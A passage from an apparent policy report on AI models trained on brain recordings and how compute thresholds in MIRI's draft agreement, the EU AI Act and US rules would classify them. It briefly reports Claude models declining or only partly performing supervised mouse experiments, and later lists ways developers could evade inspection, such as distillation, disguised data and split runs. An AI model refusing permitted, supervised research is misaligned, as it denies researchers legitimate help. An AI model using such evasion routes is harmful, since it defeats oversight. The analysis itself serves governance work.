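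Such a gain could come from the additional training alone. One useful control is to train a copy of the model for just as long on scans paired with the wrong parts of the story. If the copy improves as much, the match between speech and brain activity did not contribute to the gain. Moussa and colleagues included a control with scrambled scans. A company deciding whether to collect brain data would instead need to compare the model with one trained on more speech or text using the same computing power.

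In a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, Toneva writes that a brain-tuned model becomes "a better general listener". That phrase could easily suggest a larger advance than the evidence she describes, which is that the model predicts the brain activity of new people hearing new stories. She wants to make language models into better model organisms, which neuroscientists can study and disturb as they would a fruit fly. She says that tuning a large model takes more brain data than any one study usually provides, and her group is working on ways to combine smaller datasets from different participants.

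#### ZUNA and thought-to-text

One company does connect its brain model to much larger ambitions. In February 2026, Zyphra, a San Francisco company that describes its mission as building human-aligned superintelligence, released ZUNA, a 380-million-parameter model of EEG (Zyphra 2026). ZUNA is a *diffusion autoencoder*, which compresses a signal and then rebuilds it by removing noise in steps. It can clean up a poor recording and estimate what a missing electrode would have recorded, using the positions and signals of the others.

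Zyphra says that ZUNA consistently beats the standard method, which fits a smooth surface through the readings from neighbouring electrodes, and that its advantage is greatest when few electrodes are available. The company offers the model free to clinics, researchers and makers of consumer headsets. These are ordinary uses for a neuroscience tool and don't suggest that ZUNA is a general learner.

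Zyphra's long-term aim is *thought-to-text*, software that would, without surgery, turn a person's brain activity into words for an AI system. Paul White, its chief business officer, expects this to be AI's next major modality after language, audio and vision. Of the builders of brain models, Zyphra comes closest to presenting its work as part of a route to superintelligence. But thought-to-text would give people a new way to communicate with AI, which would not by itself make the AI more capable.

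The two goals could converge if millions of people wore such headsets, because the company would then have a large supply of brain recordings paired with words, the kind of data that brain-tuning now lacks. But scalp EEG is a blurred signal, and ZUNA is still far from being able to read sentences.

### Claude Opus 5 and one mouse

General AI can also help neuroscience by running experiments. In December 2026 Gabriel Ocana-Santero, head of the San Francisco start-up Exin Therapeutics, posted on X that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had built a model of a living mouse over three nights. That post is the company's account of the work, and IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* notes that the data come from a single animal and that no peer-reviewed paper supports the result.

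Exin put the mouse in a chamber with four screens and a sound system. Claude received the mouse's EEG, electrical muscle activity, motion sensor readings and overhead video, and could choose what the mouse saw and heard. The researchers ruled out some stimuli in advance, such as rapid flashes that could cause a seizure. According to Antipov (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 взялся за клонирование живого мозга. Хватило 25 часов*, the researchers let Claude plan the experiment and gave it a total of 25 hours with the equipment.

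Before each batch of trials, Claude used its model to predict the mouse's reactions. It then ran the trials, compared the results with the predictions, revised the model and planned the next batch. On the third night it completed 2,185 trials and retrained the model 12 times. If the 25 hours were split evenly across the three nights, it ran about one trial every 14 seconds that night.

On 390 trials that the model had not trained on, the correlation between the predicted and actual frequency of a reaction was 0.95 for being startled, 0.91 for waking up and 0.78 for starting to move. As Antipov points out, 0.95 does not mean the model got 95% of the reactions right. If a loud click startles the mouse in 60% of trials and a soft tone in 10%, a model that predicts 30% and 5% has a perfect correlation, although it is wrong about both rates and cannot predict which particular clicks will startle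 the mouse.

The model did best with sounds and noticeably worse with images and video, and it often underestimated how strong a reaction would be. It reproduced the balance of slow and fast brain waves during sleep and waking fairly well, but was much worse at predicting how a stimulus would change them. 凤凰网's *Claude开始克隆大脑了！三夜造出“数字鼠”，黑客帝国既视感* (2026) gives overall correlations of 0.93 for neck-muscle activity, 0.88 for movement and 0.73 for EEG. It also claims that Claude copied the mouse's neural logic, but these correlations don't support that. EEG sums the activity of huge numbers of cells, so the model contains no individual neurons and is much cruder than the digital twins of the visual cortex.

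Ocana-Santero considers the AI's independence the main result, because it could find gaps in its own model and design experiments to fill them. The model improved every night, but that might be because it had more data each night. A fair test would compare Claude's choices with the same number of stimuli picked at random or by one of the simpler algorithms that researchers already use. Exin also has a commercial interest in the result. Y Combinator's *Exin Therapeutics* describes the company as an AI platform for finding drugs that change brain activity, starting with epilepsy.

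In October Exin let another Claude model, Sonnet, choose a gene therapy for a mouse with epilepsy, pick the site in the brain and steer the machine that injected it. A veterinarian opened the skull and supervised, and every irreversible step needed approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse* reports that Exin first tried Opus 5.5, which would not work on any biological experiment. Opus 5 planned the whole operation but would not carry it out. Anthropic's safeguards thus already affect which neuroscience its models can help with, and their effect varies by model.

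If Exin's method holds up, it could make each hour of recording more informative. It would only partly ease the shortage of brain data, because it would not speed up recording. The experiment benefited only the model of the mouse, which was retrained, while Claude's weights stayed unchanged. Such experiments could continue under a halt that kept existing AI models in use, but not under one that shut those models down, however the law classified the mouse model.

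### How much general AI has gained

General AI has gained very little from brain data so far. The clearest improvements are in small image classifiers' robustness to noise and speech models' performance on certain tasks. No study described here shows that brain data made a leading language model more capable, or gave any model an ability that ordinary training data could not have provided.

The largest claim comes from The Biological Computing Co., which presented its work at Amazon's re:Invent conference in 2026. The company said it had observed how about 150,000 rat neurons in a dish respond to electrical signals and had turned the results into an algorithm for ordinary chips. According to 聯合新聞網's *AI耗電有解？* (2026), the company says the algorithm makes its video generator ten times faster on the same hardware and cuts its running cost by 80%. If cost depended only on computing time, a tenfold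 speed-up would cut it by 90%, so the two figures may come from different tests. Engineers have many ways to speed up video generation without biology, so to credit the rat cells, the company would have to show that its algorithm beats the best of those methods.

It also demonstrated neurons in a dish playing blackjack. A camera read the cards, electrodes passed the values to the cells, and software interpreted their firing as a decision to stand, which won the hand. Winning one hand is not evidence of skill, because a player who always stands will win some hands.

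Brain research might nonetheless one day make AI much more efficient. Jean-Rémi King, one of TRIBE v2's developers, told IBM that people learn to speak from "a few million words" with a brain that uses 20 watts, whereas language models need trillions of words. If researchers worked out how the brain learns from so little and built the method into AI, developers could train powerful models with far less data and computing power. Limits on training compute would then offer much weaker protection.

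TRIBE v2 is unlikely to reveal that method. It predicts how adults who already know a language respond to films and stories, and its developers acknowledge that it treats the brain as a passive observer. Learning a language changes the connections between neurons over years, and an hour in a scanner barely captures those changes. An early sign of danger would therefore be a model that uses brain data to learn an ordinary skill from much less text, speech or video than a model of the same size needs without brain data.

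## Rules that could sort brain models from general AI

Lawmakers and campaigners have drafted several rules that limit AI by the size of its training runs. None has a category for neural-activity models, so the general terms would apply to them.

### What MIRI's agreement would allow

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a neuroscience laboratory would face separate limits on its training runs and its research, and it could comply with one set while violating the other.

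Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to give officials access to the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if they saw worrying abilities. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because anyone can already download many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

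MIRI would restrict only research that materially advances progress towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It lists scientific discovery among the protected applications, so ordinary work on a digital twin appears to be allowed. But this protection applies only to the research rules, not to the FLOP limits, so training a brain model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could be illegal even if the research itself were lawful.

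The oversight body could make exceptions for activities it considers safe. MIRI gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. An exception could allow a supervised run above 10^24 or presume approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The body could add an exception for neural-activity models, but the United States or China could veto this.

The rules on chips would affect laboratories sooner than the FLOP limits would. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Willeke and colleagues trained OmniMouse on a Stanford cluster, using eight H100s for the smaller versions and up to 80 for the largest. Stanford would have to register that cluster and open it to inspectors, whatever its researchers ran on it. The rule would not apply to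 a laboratory with a single eight-chip machine.

### The earlier draft treaty

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published an earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, online to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has the same FLOP limits but a somewhat different procedure. A developer could go ahead if the treaty's agency did not answer its request within 30 days, but the agency could extend that deadline any number of times. Exceptions would need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council.

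The treaty's research rules are much stricter. They cover any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable or cheaper to develop, and any research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. They have no general exemption for specific applications. The treaty's agency would decide which restricted research governments ban and which they monitor, so some of it could continue.

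Brain emulation would almost certainly fall under these rules. The draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and a working emulation would do all three without being machine learning in the usual sense. The cell-by-cell simulation of the mouse cortex might also be covered. The later agreement would therefore suit people who hope emulation will offer a way around a halt better, because it only leaves open the possibility of restricting such work.

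The two texts would probably treat OmniMouse's training method differently. Willeke and colleagues entered the method, which divides training among many chips, in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and set the leaderboard's 22nd record. Under If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, strategies for dividing training among chips count as methods used to create frontier models, so a faster one would be restricted research. The later agreement restricts a new training method only if it would significantly increase general models' capabilities, dramatically cut the computing they need, or help developers evade monitoring. The OmniMouse method probably meets none of these conditions, since its record was one of a long series.

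### European and American thresholds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the Act's preamble, models with at least a billion parameters that are trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data should count as general.

That guide works badly for brain models. OmniMouse-80M has 894 million parameters, most of them in its identity tables. Each additional neuron adds 256 parameters, so about 410,000 more neurons, or roughly ten more mice, would take the model past a billion and make it "general" even if it had learned nothing new about the world. The 300M version already has 1.1 billion parameters.

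The European Commission offered a better test in its July 2025 guidelines. A model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Models with a narrow task don't count, even above that threshold, and the Commission's examples include models that only transcribe speech or model the weather. Neural-activity models that output predicted activity would therefore fall outside the category at any size. The EU's AI Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Its strictest duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, where it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, but the EU does not ban training at any size.

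In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10^23. Officials worried that such models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen even if they were much smaller than frontier language models. The order would have covered ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale trained with about 10^24 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

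The order is a useful precedent for sorting models by what they learned from, but it gives weaker support for a special limit on brain models. It set a lower threshold for biological models because they posed a specific danger that ordinary language models of the same size did not. Nobody has shown that training on brain recordings creates a comparable danger, so the precedent might equally support treating brain models like any other narrow model. The order also left "primarily" undefined, which would matter a lot for brain models.

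### How much computing OmniMouse used

A rule of thumb for transformers puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter for each token, two for making a prediction and four for learning from the error. For an 80-million-parameter model that goes through 150 billion tokens once, this gives

6 × 80 million × 150 billion ≈ 7 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/140 of the level at which MIRI would start to monitor a run. But the estimate has two large errors that work in opposite directions.

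The first estimate overstates the computation needed for one pass through the data. The 150 billion tokens are raw readings, which OmniMouse compresses before most of the computation. A two-second chunk with 4,096 neurons, each read about eight times a second, contains roughly 65,000 readings, but the main part of the network processes only 4,096 tokens. With 115 million shared parameters, the formula gives 2.8 trillion operations per chunk. It leaves out the attention calculations and most of the decoder's queries, so 5 trillion is a safer figure. The collection fills about 2.3 million such chunks, so one pass takes about 10^19 FLOP, a sixth of the first estimate.

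The formula also assumes a single pass, whereas Willeke and colleagues trained each model for at least 250,000 steps. The number of passes depends on how many chunks the network processes in each step:

| Chunks per step | Passes over the data | Total FLOP | Times below 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7 | 8 × 10^19 | 125 |
| 512 | 56 | 6 × 10^20 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 450 | 5 × 10^21 | 2 |

With 64 chunks per step, the two errors nearly cancel. A larger batch seems more likely for a model trained on several machines, so the middle row is probably a better guess. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

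As a check based on the hardware, 80 H100s at half their top speed perform about 4 × 10^16 operations a second at the precision OmniMouse used. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about three days and 10^24 in about ten months. If the largest version trained for more than three days on all 80 chips at that speed, it would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

How officials count compute matters as much as the size of any one run. Willeke and colleagues plot accuracy against the FLOP of the shared network and leave out the neuron-specific parameters. This omission hardly changes the total, because each step looks up only a small part of the tables that hold those parameters. But the extra training they gave each saved copy adds nearly half to the compute of a 250,000-step run. If all 17 models in their scaling study trained for equally long with 512 chunks per step, the whole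 study used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, almost exactly the monitoring threshold. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large-scale searches over a model's settings, so officials could reasonably treat such a study as one run.

We can use the middle estimate to calculate how much OmniMouse would have to grow to reach each threshold. If the recordings and the shared network grew by the same factor and the number of passes stayed the same, training compute would rise with the square of that factor.

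| Threshold | FLOP | Growth in both recordings and network | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, monitoring | 10^22 | 4 times | 1,300 |
| EU, general-purpose guideline; US, biological models (revoked) | 10^23 | 12 times | 4,000 |
| MIRI, ban | 10^24 | 40 times | 13,000 |
| EU, systemic risk; US bill of September 2026 | 10^25 | 125 times | 40,000 |

A well-funded project with ten microscopes could record about 5,000 sessions a year, enough to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 within months and the ban threshold of 10^24 in less than three years. This assumes that more data would make larger networks worthwhile, which is uncertain given the plateau at 80 million parameters. If the network stayed the same size, the project would need about 5,000 sessions to reach the monitoring threshold and 500,000, or a century of recording, to reach the ban.

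### Six tests on three models

Officials could use several other properties to separate brain models from general AI. The table applies six possible tests to OmniMouse, TRIBE v2 and the twin that Wang and colleagues built.

| Condition for permission | Wang and colleagues' twin | OmniMouse | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training used less than 10^22 FLOP | Passes | Probably passes | Passes, unless its backbones' training counts |
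| Training data are brain recordings and what accompanied them | Passes | Passes | Fails, because its backbones learned from other text, speech and video |
| Network is not a transformer | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Stated purpose is neuroscience | Passes | Passes | Unclear, because Meta also hopes to improve AI |
| No pretrained general backbone | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| No notable abilities outside neural prediction | Untested, likely to pass | Untested, likely to pass | Depends on whether Llama's abilities count |

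#### Training compute

An inspector can check computing power more easily than anything else in the table. Large runs need many expensive chips, which use a lot of electricity, and MIRI's proposal would already place inspectors in the buildings that house them. The developer can't change the total by describing the model differently.

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would cover ESM3, a specialized protein model, and a version of OmniMouse 40 times its present size. It would allow Centaur, a language model that psychologists fine-tuned on people's choices, because the fine-tuning used very little computing. That may be acceptable, since the general model Centaur was built from was already public. The rule would have a more serious gap if neuroscientists worked out how the brain learns from so little data, because a dangerous model might then need only a small training run.

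TRIBE v2 raises the question of whether to count the compute used to train a model's pretrained components. Its own training took at most about 10^21 FLOP, but it uses the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 gives up to 9 trillion training tokens, so by the rule of thumb that version took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If officials counted this compute, every small laboratory that downloaded a language model would be recorded as having done a monitored run, although it had added almost nothing to the world's supply of AI.

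#### Training data

Training data is the most promising basis for a rule, given how much language models owe to the breadth of their training text. The rule would have to specify how to measure the share that comes from brains. In each two-second chunk, OmniMouse receives about 65,000 raw readings from neurons and 138,000 pixel values from the film, so by that count it trains mostly on film. If officials count tokens instead, the same chunk can contain 45,000 neural tokens and only 3,840 video tokens, which would make the training data mostly brain activity.

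A developer could exploit this by calling almost anything a stimulus. It could record one volunteer reading for an hour, add a trillion words that no volunteer read, and describe the whole collection as brain data with its stimuli. The rule would miss a model trained on that collection unless it also covered the stimuli. But a strict rule would exclude TRIBE v2 because of its backbones.

Inspectors could check the data reasonably well if they looked beyond the training files, since a table of numbers can encode anything, including text disguised as spikes. Real recordings come with raw files from the microscope or scanner, records of each animal or volunteer, and approval from an ethics board, all of which would be difficult to fake for thousands of hours of data. Inspectors could also repeat part of the training on the declared data and see whether they get the same model, as MIRI proposes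 for checking how chips are used.

#### Architecture

A rule against transformers would be the easiest to check but the least useful. It would ban OmniMouse but permit a general model built from recurrent networks, which some developers already use for language. Whether it covered the twin would depend on a fine distinction, because the version Wang and colleagues released adds attention to its recurrent cells.

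MIRI's list of approved techniques is meant to stop large runs from using new methods, not to sort models by type, but it might still cause trouble for neuroscience. Most of OmniMouse's parts come from ordinary machine learning and could be on the list from the start. But a laboratory with a new way to turn neurons into tokens would have to wait for approval, even if the method was useful only for neurons.

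#### Stated purpose

The EU's research exemption depends on a model's purpose, and all three models would probably qualify when their makers use them only for research. An inspector can check whether the work matches the grant applications and ethics approvals. But inspectors can't see intentions directly, and a developer who relabels a general model as neuroscience would write a convincing application.

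A strict purpose test would also penalize developers for being open about their aims. Meta named better AI as one of its hopes for TRIBE v2, but another team with the same hope could leave it out. Developers who disclose their funding would face a similar problem. Willeke and colleagues acknowledge support from the US intelligence and defence establishments and from an institute that studies artificial and natural intelligence together. An official who judged by purpose might treat that support as a warning sign, but it is weak evidence of what a model of the mouse visual cortex can do.

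A developer's statement of a model's purpose is more useful as a promise. If the developer declares that the model is for predicting brain activity and then sells it as an assistant, officials have a clear violation to act on.

#### Pretrained backbones

A ban on general backbones would stop a developer from fine-tuning a language model on a few brain scans and calling the result a brain model. It would also exclude TRIBE v2 and probably many speech implants that use a language model to turn uncertain guesses into likely sentences. The Commission's guidelines partly avoid this problem by treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

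Inspectors could often check whether a network's training started from random weights. Those weights are generated from a short number called a seed, so inspectors could regenerate them from the declared seed and repeat the first steps of training. The results would not match if the network had started from somebody else's weights.

But developers could keep a general model's knowledge without its weights. Someone who saw only the last stage of TRIBE v2's training would find a small transformer starting from random weights and a file of numbers, but not the backbones that produced those numbers. A developer could also train a new network to imitate a general model's outputs, a method called *distillation*. A rule about backbones therefore has to cover data that a general model produced.

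#### Measured abilities

Only an ability test measures what people fear, and it is the hardest to design. OmniMouse processes film, so a small network attached to its first layers could probably tell some photographs apart. If officials allowed no ability outside modeling neural activity, they would ban OmniMouse for a task that free image classifiers do better.

A better rule would depend on whether training on brain data gave the model more ability than the same amount of computing would have given it with ordinary data. Evaluators would train a copy of the network on ordinary video or text and give both versions the same tasks. If the brain model learned new tasks faster or from fewer examples, that would be a reason to worry about it even if it was small. For TRIBE v2, evaluators would compare the full model with its frozen backbones alone, so any difference would come from the layers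 trained on scans.

The comparison requires a second training run for every test, so evaluators would probably use smaller versions of large models. They could miss an ability that appears only at full size, or one they did not think to test. MIRI would let officials require tests, but only of models from declared runs, which start at 10^22 FLOP. By this report's estimates, officials could not require tests of the twin or TRIBE v2, and probably not of OmniMouse-80M.

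### A combined rule

Each test misses something that another would catch, so a workable rule would need several of them. The exception in MIRI's agreement provides a natural place for one. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would remain free, and neural-activity models above that level would get a presumption of approval if they met four conditions:

- The total compute stays below 10^23 FLOP, counting every run that contributed to the final weights.
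- The developer declares all the data, and every hour of film, speech or text comes with an hour of brain recording from an animal or person who was experiencing it.
- The network starts from random weights, or uses only frozen backbones from a public list of models that anyone can already download.
- Independent evaluators test the shared network for outside abilities at 10^22 FLOP and again each time the compute triples.

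A model that failed a condition would go back to the ordinary approval process, so the rule would do less harm if it excluded something useful. For example, Moussa and colleagues' brain-tuned speech models would not qualify because brain-tuning changes their weights. But MIRI would still allow further training of an existing model up to 10^23 FLOP, and would not require approval below 10^22.

The cap of 10^23 would allow an OmniMouse about 12 times its present size, with some 4,000 sessions and more than a billion shared parameters. The Commission and the Biden order set the same level for their own purposes, and it is the limit in MIRI's agreement for retraining existing models. None of these choices is based on evidence about brain models, because nobody has any for brain models that large.

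A rule requiring an hour of brain recording for each hour of stimulus would keep out most general data. Someone trying to train a large language model under the neuroscience exception would run short of volunteers well before chips. At 150 words a minute, a developer would need about 25 million hours of recordings to include as many words as GPT-3 trained on (roughly 225 billion), which is about 500 times what Neuralink's trial participants have streamed.

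The rule seems to give sensible answers in the cases that worry each side. A much larger mouse model would qualify for the exception. A successor to TRIBE v2 would qualify if it kept using public backbones, but Meta could not train a stronger language model for it under the exception. A company that added a few hundred hours of recordings to a huge collection of video and text would fail the data condition. A company that fine-tuned a language model on genuine recordings alone would fail the backbone condition.

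### Where the combined rule could fail

The most dangerous model that would meet three of the conditions is one that learned how a brain learns. It could be small, start from random weights and train only on genuine recordings. Only the ability tests could catch it, and only if it was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP or its developer submitted it voluntarily. Supporters of emulation would consider a model that began to reproduce a brain's reasoning a success, but it would fail under the rule, so drafters would have to decide in advance what to do with it.

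Officials could extend the tests below 10^22 FLOP, but that would bring in hundreds of small laboratories. They could instead ask laboratories to publish a short declaration of the data and backbones behind any brain model above, say, 10^20 FLOP, and test a few of these models at random. The declaration would take an honest laboratory an afternoon, but a dishonest one could simply not declare its model.

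The compute cap would also weaken with time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given language ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP five years from now could match one that takes 2.4 × 10^25 today. MIRI intends its research restrictions to slow this trend, and would let the head of the oversight body lower thresholds immediately for 30 days in an emergency. No one has measured how quickly brain models become more efficient, so officials would have to rely on the figure for language.

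The condition on paired recordings works only while recordings are scarce. A laboratory could not record 25 million hours, but a million people wearing cheap EEG headsets could do it in 25 hours each. The EEG signal might add almost no information beyond the words, but the collection would still count as paired brain data. Drafters could reduce this risk by setting a minimum quality for recordings or by separately capping the amount of language in the collection.

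A developer could also split the work to stay under the cap, training one network on vision and another on speech and combining them later. Counting every run that contributed to the final weights would cover simple cases like this. It would miss a developer who used the first network's outputs as training data for the next, unless the declaration covered data produced by other models.

The rule would classify models but would not cover the knowledge behind them. The speed record from the OmniMouse project shows that a neuroscience team can improve language-model training without training an important language model. Officials could ask such teams to submit new training methods for review before publication, but that would slow ordinary science, and researchers would disagree about which methods are general. MIRI also considers placing auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish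 from restricted research, which could include large brain-modelling groups.

Training data would be hardest to check when it comes from people. Under MIRI's agreement, officials could examine all the training data for a monitored run, with safeguards such as logs of who looked at what. For a model of human brains, representatives of two rival governments might see recordings from patients with epilepsy or paralysis, who agreed to share them with a hospital. Some participants would refuse to allow this. Inspectors could instead see the recordings only at the hospital, without names, and check a random sample against the scanner's logs. That would probably be enough to detect invented data, but privacy laws in many countries would have to allow it.
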